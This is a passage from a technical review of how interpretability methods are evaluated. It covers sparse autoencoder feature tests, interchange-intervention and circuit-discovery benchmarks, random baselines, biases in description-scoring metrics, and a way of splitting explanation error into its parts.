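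Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. Absorption is one possible cause, since a larger SAE has more specialised features that can fire in place of general ones. Larger SAEs usually reconstruct activations better and get better description scores, so someone who chooses a size by those measures alone won't notice the drop in sensitivity.

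### Stability across training runs

Features that pass both tests may still be accidents of one training run. The usual check, as with vision models, is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and measure the cosine similarity of matched features. If two unrelated random dictionaries each had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical size for Gemma 2 2B, the best match for any one direction would have a similarity of only about 0.1. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, but the matched features still differ substantially.

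The two runs must not share a starting dictionary, as Brzozowski and Chung's results on vision models showed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that an SAE explained 80% of the variation in the activations after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If two runs start from the same dictionary, and each direction ends at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point after unrelated changes in each run, corresponding directions will have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even though the runs have found nothing in common.

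Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a feature's recurrence across runs does not by itself validate its meaning. Mistakes can also recur. A training penalty that favours a single "tax law" feature over separate features for tax and law will do so in every run. Stability is most useful for rejecting features, because a feature that appears in only one of several runs is weak evidence about the model.

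### Task benchmarks

Researchers can also judge features by how well they perform a task with a known answer. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, combines several such tests with reconstruction measures and automated description scores. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier work tested SAE features on detecting known concepts, removing misleading correlations, separating related facts, and making a model forget something.

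*Sparse probing*, for example, tests how well a few features can detect a concept, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review, or the programming language of a piece of code. The researcher picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it, then trains a simple classifier to predict the concept from that feature alone or from the best five. High accuracy shows that the SAE has concentrated information about the concept in a few features.

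The test has two weaknesses. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Even a real match shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### Interchange interventions

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for circuits and another for testing units this way. The second track uses *interchange interventions*, which replace part of an activation with the value it takes on another input.

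One of its examples concerns addition. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to at school, with an internal variable for carrying the one. A researcher believes that certain features hold this variable, and tests the belief as follows:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and record the values of the suspected features.
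3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, but set those features to the values from 30 + 47.
4. Compare the answer with the school method's answer when the carry is 0 and everything else stays the same, which is 32.

An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the answer is still 42, the features don't control the carry. If it is 77, they hold much more than the carry, because swapping them replaced the whole sum. The score is the percentage of input pairs for which the model's answer matches the prediction.

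The benchmark applies this test to several *featurizers*, which map a hidden vector to a set of features. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a supervised method, starts with random directions at right angles and trains them until swapping the values along them produces the predicted answers. The other featurizers are neurons (here, the plain entries of the hidden vector), principal components and SAE features. As a control, Mueller and colleagues also swap the entire vector.

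The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct answer and then retrieves its letter. Each cell gives the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Units | Answer letter | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 88 (94) | 76 (88) |
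| Neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) |
| SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) |
| Entire vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) |

These scores depend on both the units and how they were selected. Neurons, principal components and SAE features come with no indication of which ones hold the answer, so Mueller and colleagues trained a mask for each type to pick the features that, when swapped, best produce the predicted answers. Because all three types use the same selection procedure, the differences between their scores are mostly due to the units. SAE features score worse than plain neurons, though the comparison may be slightly unfair to the SAE because its mask has to choose among far more features. DAS has no separate selection step, so its lead over neurons could come from better directions or from the way it finds them.

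The best-layer scores are weak evidence about the units. Even swapping the entire vector scores 100 for the answer letter at one layer, presumably because the vector there holds the answer and little else that affects the output. The mean over layers is a better measure of whether a method can isolate a variable, though it includes layers where the variable may not exist.

On most of the benchmark's other tasks, SAE features again did no better than neurons. This evidence covers only variables that a researcher has already named and has training data for, not the exploratory work that SAEs are better suited to.

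A low score can be ambiguous, as the results for the carry-the-one variable show. Every method scored at chance on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged 54 and SAE features averaged 38. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that none of these units captures. A low score for an SAE is evidence against its features only if some other set of units passes the same test.

Later in 2025, a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop invited new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this track, with two versions of DAS that use non-linear functions during training. One adds a small neural network, and the other adds a single simple function. On questions about cities, the simpler version raised the mean score on Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country,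 and from 63 to 72 for the language. The version with the neural network did about the same. On the carry variable, the simpler version scored 53, no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible featurizer may compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

Even with linear directions, a successful swap doesn't prove that the unedited model works as hypothesized. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a two-entry activation illustrates. The first entry is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second entry affects the output, but is always 0 in normal use. Suppose we take the activation (−1, 0) and replace its component along the direction halfway between the two axes with the component from (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The change in the second entry changes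 the output, although the concept normally has no effect on the output.

With an SAE, an edit can also change the output through reconstruction error. If D is the matrix of feature directions, z the original feature values and z′ the edited ones, then replacing the activation h with the SAE's output for z′ also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps this remainder:

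```
h′ = h + D(z′ − z)
```

If z′ equals z, this edit leaves the activation unchanged, so any effect on the output comes from the changed features. However, h′ may still not resemble an activation the model would produce by itself.

### Random models

A high score means little unless we know what score the same test gives for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

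The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the trained version scored higher on smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance. The score therefore depends on structure in the activations, but the model need not have learned that structure.

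Part of the explanation is that most features in the random models fired on only one token or a few. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can pick this up. A feature that fires on "the" is then correctly described as "the word 'the'". Such a feature would probably also pass intruder detection and the sensitivity test. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if they are more abstract, but the fuzzing score does not reflect this difference.

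A good score on a random model therefore shows that this score, on this kind of text, is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show that the SAE is broken or that the descriptions are false. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained network. They suggest that useful chess concepts are not rare in the way that words are, so a random network doesn't pass them on in a form that an SAE can easily find.

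### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, the decoder's directions are random and never change. In a softer version, they can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random start stays at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so training can change only the threshold at which each feature fires and what it adds to the output. Results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

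| SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. As in MIB, a trained mask selects the features.

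Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons may reflect too little data as much as real equality. Still, the gaps are often small, so learned features contribute much less to a probing score of 0.72 than they seem to.

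Despite their names, the baselines are also not fully random, because training can still change their directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. However, when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to about 0.3, the score for causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with one feature fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

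More importantly, both baselines that restrict the decoder let the encoder train freely. Description scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder decides, so features with a decoder near its random start scored 0.88, as expected, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The baseline with a random encoder is more relevant to description scores. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, and the trained SAE clearly beats it.

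Reconstruction separates trained SAEs from the baselines most reliably, but it doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, each active at a different frequency. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the common directions well and miss most of the rare ones.

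Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and comparing each measure separately. Someone who can train only one should compare against the random encoder if people will read the features, or the random decoder if people will use the directions to edit the model.

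## Testing the explanation procedure with the representation fixed

To compare explanation procedures, a researcher keeps the units the same and changes only the procedure, such as how a language model writes the descriptions or how a search ranks the parts of a network. Any flaw in the units then affects every procedure, so it is less likely to account for a difference between them. The result shows which procedure works better on these units, but not whether the units themselves are good.

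The comparison also needs controls that contain no real explanation. If a description taken from the wrong feature scores as well as the correct description, or a random circuit scores as well as a carefully chosen one, the score isn't measuring the explanation.

### Scoring descriptions without reading them

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule can score high on fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, without using the feature's description, even though a high score should mean that the description is accurate. The paper used past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. The main sample was 1,001 runs on 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2. Language models that read the descriptions had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens, ignoring both the description and the text, reached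 0.969.

The rule works because of the way the software prepares the test items:

1. In each snippet where the feature fires, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's maximum.
2. It then counts all the tokens on which the feature is active, however weakly, and averages this count over the active snippets. Rounded up, the average is n.
3. In each snippet where the feature doesn't fire, it marks n tokens.

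Suppose every active snippet has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches 30% of the maximum, so each active snippet gets one mark. But n is 3, so each inactive snippet gets three marks. Anyone who knows n can be right every time by answering "no" when a snippet has three marks and "yes" otherwise. In the stored GPT-2 runs, active snippets had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

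This rule has one unfair advantage, because it uses n, which comes from the activations and isn't given to the scorer models. So Chen tried a rule that uses only the marks visible in a run. It answers "yes" when a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet, and it scored 0.905. Chen had chosen this rule after seeing the data, so a preregistered test followed on 500 other features. There the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

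Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring software. The software also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

In other test sets, the position of the marked token gives away the answer. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 snippets to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91% of active snippets peak on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever that token is marked scores 0.979. In simulation, where the scorer predicts each token's activation, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. The current version of delphi, the open-source software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, marks the same position in every inactive text, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978.

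Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it meets two conditions on the same test items:

```
score with the real description    >  score of the best explanation-free rule
score with a shuffled description  ≤  score of the best explanation-free rule
```

An explanation-free rule may use token positions, the marks, and which snippet each token belongs to, but not the text or the description. A shuffled description is the description of a different feature. The shuffled-description condition is needed because a scorer might do well by picking out unusual-looking words, whatever the description says.

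The stored GPT-2 runs fail the first condition, but the language models were not necessarily counting marks. Chen rebuilt the items so that inactive snippets had the same pattern of marks as active ones. The counting rule fell to chance (0.499), while Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.86 on both versions. This fits Paulo and colleagues' study, where randomly assigned descriptions scored near chance, which would be surprising if the scorer had relied on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the position cue. It accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those snippets may instead be harder to judge.

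To see whether a scorer could meet both conditions, Chen built simulation items for 49 features and left out the position cue. Each item was a 64-token window of web text. Chen cut half of the windows so that the feature's activation fell at a random position, and chose the other half at random. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text.

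| Prediction | Mean correlation with true activations |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real description | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the real description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| True average activation of each window | 0.166 |
| Best position for each feature separately | 0.171 |

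The rules in the last two rows use the true activations, so their scores are upper limits on what such rules could achieve. Jev clearly depends on the description. It scores higher than every rule in the table, but its lead over the window averages is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Llama also uses the description, but its lead over the last row is too small to be sure of. A correlation of 0.331 is still modest, since it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the activations.

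For the same features, Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets. The windows lacked the position cue and were also longer, so either difference could have caused the drop. In a further experiment, Chen varied length and centring separately. Scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token snippets than on 64-token ones, while centring made almost no difference (−0.006).

Chen concludes that the level of a score on these datasets is weak evidence about the description, but Chen does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked features similarly on Neuronpedia's snippets and on the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the one pair of SAEs with a published gap that Chen could rescore, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But the evidence on rankings is limited. A preregistered test showed no sign that the position cue had reordered features,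 but it also showed none after Chen planted a cue. The planted cue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so it is unknown whether the test could detect a real reordering. Van der Ben and colleagues, who varied pipeline settings, could not have found these cues, because a cue present under every setting does not make scores vary.

Some methods have a language model put an activation directly into words. For these, the obvious control is to withhold the activation rather than to shuffle. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this and found that, for some tasks, the describing model could get everything in its descriptions from the input text alone. An accurate description of that kind may be about the text rather than the model's internal state.

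### Metrics that miss broad or narrow descriptions

Even with clean test items, the formula that turns judgements into a score can favour the wrong description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

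| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall alone doesn't show that the description "animal" is too broad, and precision alone doesn't show that "dog" is too narrow. A very common check is to show people a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits them, but this measures only recall.

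Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics. In the missing-labels test, they took the correct description and randomly deleted half of the labels marking where it applies, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on simulated neurons and on real ones from vision and language models, and passed a metric if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons.

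Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy, the usual metric for detection and fuzzing, failed. On real neurons, it fell in 99% of cases when labels were missing but in only 54% when there were extra labels.

The trouble is that most features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 texts and its description fits exactly those ten, so both balanced accuracy and F1 are 1. Now broaden the description so that it also fits ten texts on which the feature is silent:

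```
balanced accuracy  =  ½ · (10/10 + 9,980/9,990)  =  0.9995
F1                 =  2 · (½ · 1) / (½ + 1)      =  0.67
```

Half of the texts that fit the description are now false positives, yet balanced accuracy has barely moved. A detection test with 20 randomly chosen inactive texts would usually miss the problem, because it has only about a 2% chance of including one of the ten extra texts. Computing F1 on a natural sample of text solves this, but requires thousands of judgements if the feature is rare. Testing on inactive texts that resemble the active ones requires fewer judgements.

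How the texts are sampled matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed both tests on evenly sampled inputs but failed the extra-labels test when half of the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, the mix used for OpenAI's 2023 simulation scores. Scores based on newly generated texts have the opposite bias. A generator given the description "dog" produces only texts about dogs, so the test misses that the neuron also fires on cats.

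Replacing the random labels, which only crudely imitate a bad description, with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. In a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, recall scored 0.67, and correlation with strong activations oversampled scored 0.66.

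### Prose against a structured language

These biases help in interpreting an experiment that changed the language of the descriptions. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free prose with short formulas modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. The formulas have a few basic elements:

| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
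| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Any member of a category | For colours, "red" or "blue" |
| Context | Another element, but only in a given setting | For colours in politics, "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

Elements can be placed in sequence, given as alternatives or made optional. For example, a feature that fires on times such as "8 p.m." is described as a field for times followed by the symbol "p.m.".

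Boggust and colleagues described 100 features per layer from each of three SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. The table compares the formulas with prose from a version of Paulo and colleagues' method. Clarity, in the last pair of columns, measures how strongly the feature responds to new texts written from the description, compared with random texts.

| SAE | Detection, prose | Detection, formula | Fuzzing, prose | Fuzzing, formula | Clarity, prose | Clarity, formula |
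|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the formulas are as accurate as prose. Their results support this for clarity, but prose scored five to nine points higher on detection and fuzzing for every SAE. Detection penalises overly broad descriptions only lightly, and clarity does the same for overly narrow ones, so the formulas may often be somewhat too narrow.

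However, the two methods differed in more than language. The explainer model saw 20 example texts when writing this kind of prose but only ten when writing formulas. Both the explainer and the evaluator also had to learn the formulas from a short definition and a few examples. To isolate the effect of the language, one would give both methods the same examples, and perhaps translate the formulas into plain English before scoring them.

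The formulas have clearer advantages in length and consistency. Their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for the prose. When the explainer was given different samples of a feature's activating texts, it produced an identical formula 33.6% of the time, but never identical prose. Consistent formulas make it easier to find features that do the same job in different layers. But a method can be consistent without being accurate, for example by describing every feature as "text".

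Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the descriptions. They showed 24 AI practitioners descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's strongest response to the three phrases minus its response to the near miss. Formulas scored at least as high as prose on 9 of the 12 features. The prose for a feature that fires on "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about the meaning of "expected to", and it activated the feature strongly.

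Prose descriptions did better than formulas for a feature that fires on days of the week when they appear in full sentences. The formula gave only the category, so many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only weakly. All 12 features already had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study compares how people understand good descriptions, not how often each method produces them.

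### Finding the important parts of a network

In circuit discovery, the explanation procedure is a search for the parts of a model that matter for a task. The circuit track of the MIB benchmark fixes these parts as the connections ("edges") between the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and compares methods for finding the edges that matter. One task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

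To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace the activity on every edge outside it with the values from a contrasting input that has, for example, different names. They then measure m, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer that suits the contrasting input. Faithfulness compares the circuit C with the full network N and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every edge has its replaced value:

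```
f(C)  =  ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )
```

If m is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, then f = 3/4, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. A value of f above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

Because f depends on the circuit's size, the benchmark computes it for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness:

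```
CMD  =  area under |1 − f(Cₖ)|, for k from 0 to 1
```

The best CMD is 0. A useless ranking of edges typically leaves f near 0 until the circuit is very large. If f stays at 0 up to half the edges and then rises linearly to 1 at full size, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark.

The most direct way to rank edges is exact patching, which replaces the activity on one edge at a time and records the change in m. This needs a separate run of the model for every edge. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from slopes. If a is the activity on an edge and δ is the change that patching would make, the estimate is

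```
estimated effect  =  (slope of m at a) · δ
```

The estimate is exact only if m changes in a straight line. Suppose m = a² and patching changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between 1 and 3, which is 4, and gets the correct effect of 4 × 2 = 8. Mueller and colleagues approximate this average with five steps.

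| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

All four rows use the same edges and the same removal rule, so neither can explain the differences. Changing the rule also affects CMD, which rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when attribution patching on GPT-2 used average activations as replacements instead of values from a contrasting input. Part of that rise is expected, because the benchmark always tests circuits with contrasting inputs.

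Surprisingly, exact patching does worse than its approximations on Qwen. One possible reason is that its scores are noisier, because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. The other is that it measures edges one at a time, while a circuit test replaces many edges together.

This matters when either of two edges is enough to produce the answer. Exact patching then scores both edges 0, as in the earlier OR example, so a small circuit leaves out both and loses the answer. Integrated gradients can avoid this when it moves all the inputs together. If the model computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), the slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 for the rest, so each edge scores one half. Exact patching also did badly on a small model that researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is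 guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.28 at picking out the true edges, while attribution patching scored 0.73.

A better estimate of each component's own effect therefore need not give a better circuit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error in the individual estimates to nonlinear operations later in the network and correct for it with a second-order term, which measures how the slope itself changes. On IOI with Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when they split the change into five steps. On Pythia 410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. In their tests, GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits, estimated individual effects less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of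 13 tasks. Someone choosing a method therefore has to decide first whether they want accurate effects for single components or a circuit that works as a whole.

Arad and colleagues divide the search into two stages, scoring the edges and then selecting a circuit from the scores, and either stage can change while the other stays fixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changed only how the scoring stage computes slopes. In the 2025 shared task, Nikankin and colleagues worked on selection, for instance by dropping edges whose scores changed sign between data samples. CMD on IOI fell to 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs.

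The benchmark's second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under f itself, and higher is better. As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking of components directly. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, largely replaces the activity of the lower-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to strengthen the model's preference for the right answer. Because the training removes many components together, it can account for joint effects that exact patching misses.

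A CPR of 5.6 means that f, averaged over sizes and tasks, is 5.6, so the circuits don't behave like the full model but favour the right answer far more strongly. Their CMD would be at least 4.6, much worse than that of random circuits. Such circuits show which components push the model towards the right answer, but they leave out components that push against it.

Arora and colleagues identified two flaws in CPR. Very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor values at others, and large circuits dominate the area, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They added a measure called compactness, which records how often the right answer still scores highest and gives small circuits more weight. They compared methods separately on five sets of units, including whole components, edges, neurons and SAE features. Their method had the highest CPR on all five, but was sometimes slightly behind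 integrated gradients on compactness.

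## Measuring how much each part contributes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to measure how much of an explanation's error each part causes, which tests that hold one part fixed do not show. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate for the network, used to answer questions about it. An explanation is good to the extent that these answers match those obtained from the network itself.

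### Class error and excess error

A researcher first has to declare three things: which questions ("queries") matter and how much weight each gets (μ), which explanations are allowed (E), and how to measure the gap between two answers (D). A query might ask what the model outputs when someone switches off a certain segment. If q(f) is the network's true answer and Sₑ(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, the error of e is

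```
L(e)  =  average of  D( q(f), Sₑ(q) )  over queries q drawn from μ
```

Let e* be the allowed explanation with the smallest error, and ê the one that the procedure returns. Then

```
L(ê)  =  L(e*)  +  [ L(ê) − L(e*) ]
         class error   excess error
```

The class error, which the paper calls residual risk, would remain even with a perfect procedure and unlimited data. It measures what the chosen units and the form of the explanation cannot express. The excess error comes from the procedure and its data. The procedure may have had too few samples or may optimise something other than L.

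The earlier AND example, in which the model outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, shows the split. Suppose we query the model's output at each of the four on/off combinations, weight them equally, and let D be the squared difference. The allowed explanations are a constant plus a weight for each input. We can turn Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal scores into surrogates of this kind by starting from 1, the output at (1, 1), and subtracting the score of each input that is off.

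| Procedure | Answers at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Total error | Class error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit | −¼, ¼, ¼, ¾ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0, ½, ½, 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Remove one at a time | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The true answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1. No choice of weights gets the error below 0.0625, so a better procedure cannot remove that much error. The rule "1 if both are on" uses the same two units and makes no errors, so the class error here comes entirely from the linear form. To find how much of a class error comes from the units, one can fit the most flexible explanation they permit, such as a table with one entry per on/off list, and measure the remaining error.

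The split assumes, first, that the queries stay the same when the units change. If each representation is tested only with queries about inputs it can describe, a crude one can look perfect. The merged unit from the AND example has no class error at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it cannot describe the other two inputs. A comparison of image segments with text boxes should therefore test both on the same altered pages.

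The ranking of procedures also depends on the queries. If the user cares only about the full input and the cases where one input is missing, (0, 0) is excluded, and one-at-a-time removal makes no errors while Shapley values have an error of 1/6. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that no set of queries is correct for every purpose, and that a researcher could pick one that favours a preferred explanation. It recommends that researchers state their choice so that readers can judge it.

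In practice, e* is also unknown unless the allowed explanations are simple. For a linear surrogate with squared error, a least-squares fit on a very large sample comes close to it. For circuits or written descriptions, researchers can only try several procedures with more data and use the lowest error found as an upper bound on the class error. If the true class error is lower, the procedures are worse than they seem.

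Even when both terms are zero, more than one explanation may fit. In an example from the paper, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs A OR B. If the queries cover only the output given X, the circuits with only A, only B and both nodes all have zero error. Adding queries would help to choose among them, though adding data would not. If someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, while the circuit with only B still outputs X. Once the queries include setting each node by hand, only the circuit with both nodes has zero error.

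A good score may also depend little on anything the network learned, as in Heap and colleagues' tests of SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes simple classifiers trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Twenty random copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

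### Pairing every representation with every procedure

Where nobody can compute the class error, a crossed experiment is more practical. It runs every representation with every procedure and compares the scores. Here is an invented example with two of each:

| | Procedure 1 | Procedure 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Representation B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
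| Average | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.7125 |

On average, B is slightly better than A. But B is better only with procedure 1, by 0.15, and A is better with procedure 2, by 0.10. Someone who tested only one procedure would get a clear answer about the representations, and the answer would depend on which procedure they happened to use. The *interaction* measures this dependence as the difference between the gains that the two representations get from switching procedures:

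```
interaction  =  (0.80 − 0.60) − (0.70 − 0.75)  =  0.20 + 0.05  =  0.25
```

If the two parts contributed independently, the interaction would be zero. In this example, the interaction accounts for 71% of the variation among the four scores (measured by squared differences from the overall average), the procedure for 26% and the representation for 3%. The representation still matters despite its small share, because replacing A with B in the best pipeline, A with procedure 2, lowers the score by 0.10.

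The two kinds of error help explain why interactions arise. Finer units can express more, which lowers the class error, but they also give the procedure more weights to estimate, which raises the excess error. Fine units may therefore be best for a procedure that uses its samples well and worst for one that doesn't. Interactions can be small, though. When Knab and colleagues paired five segmentation methods with four versions of LIME, the choice of version made almost no difference for any of the segmentation methods.

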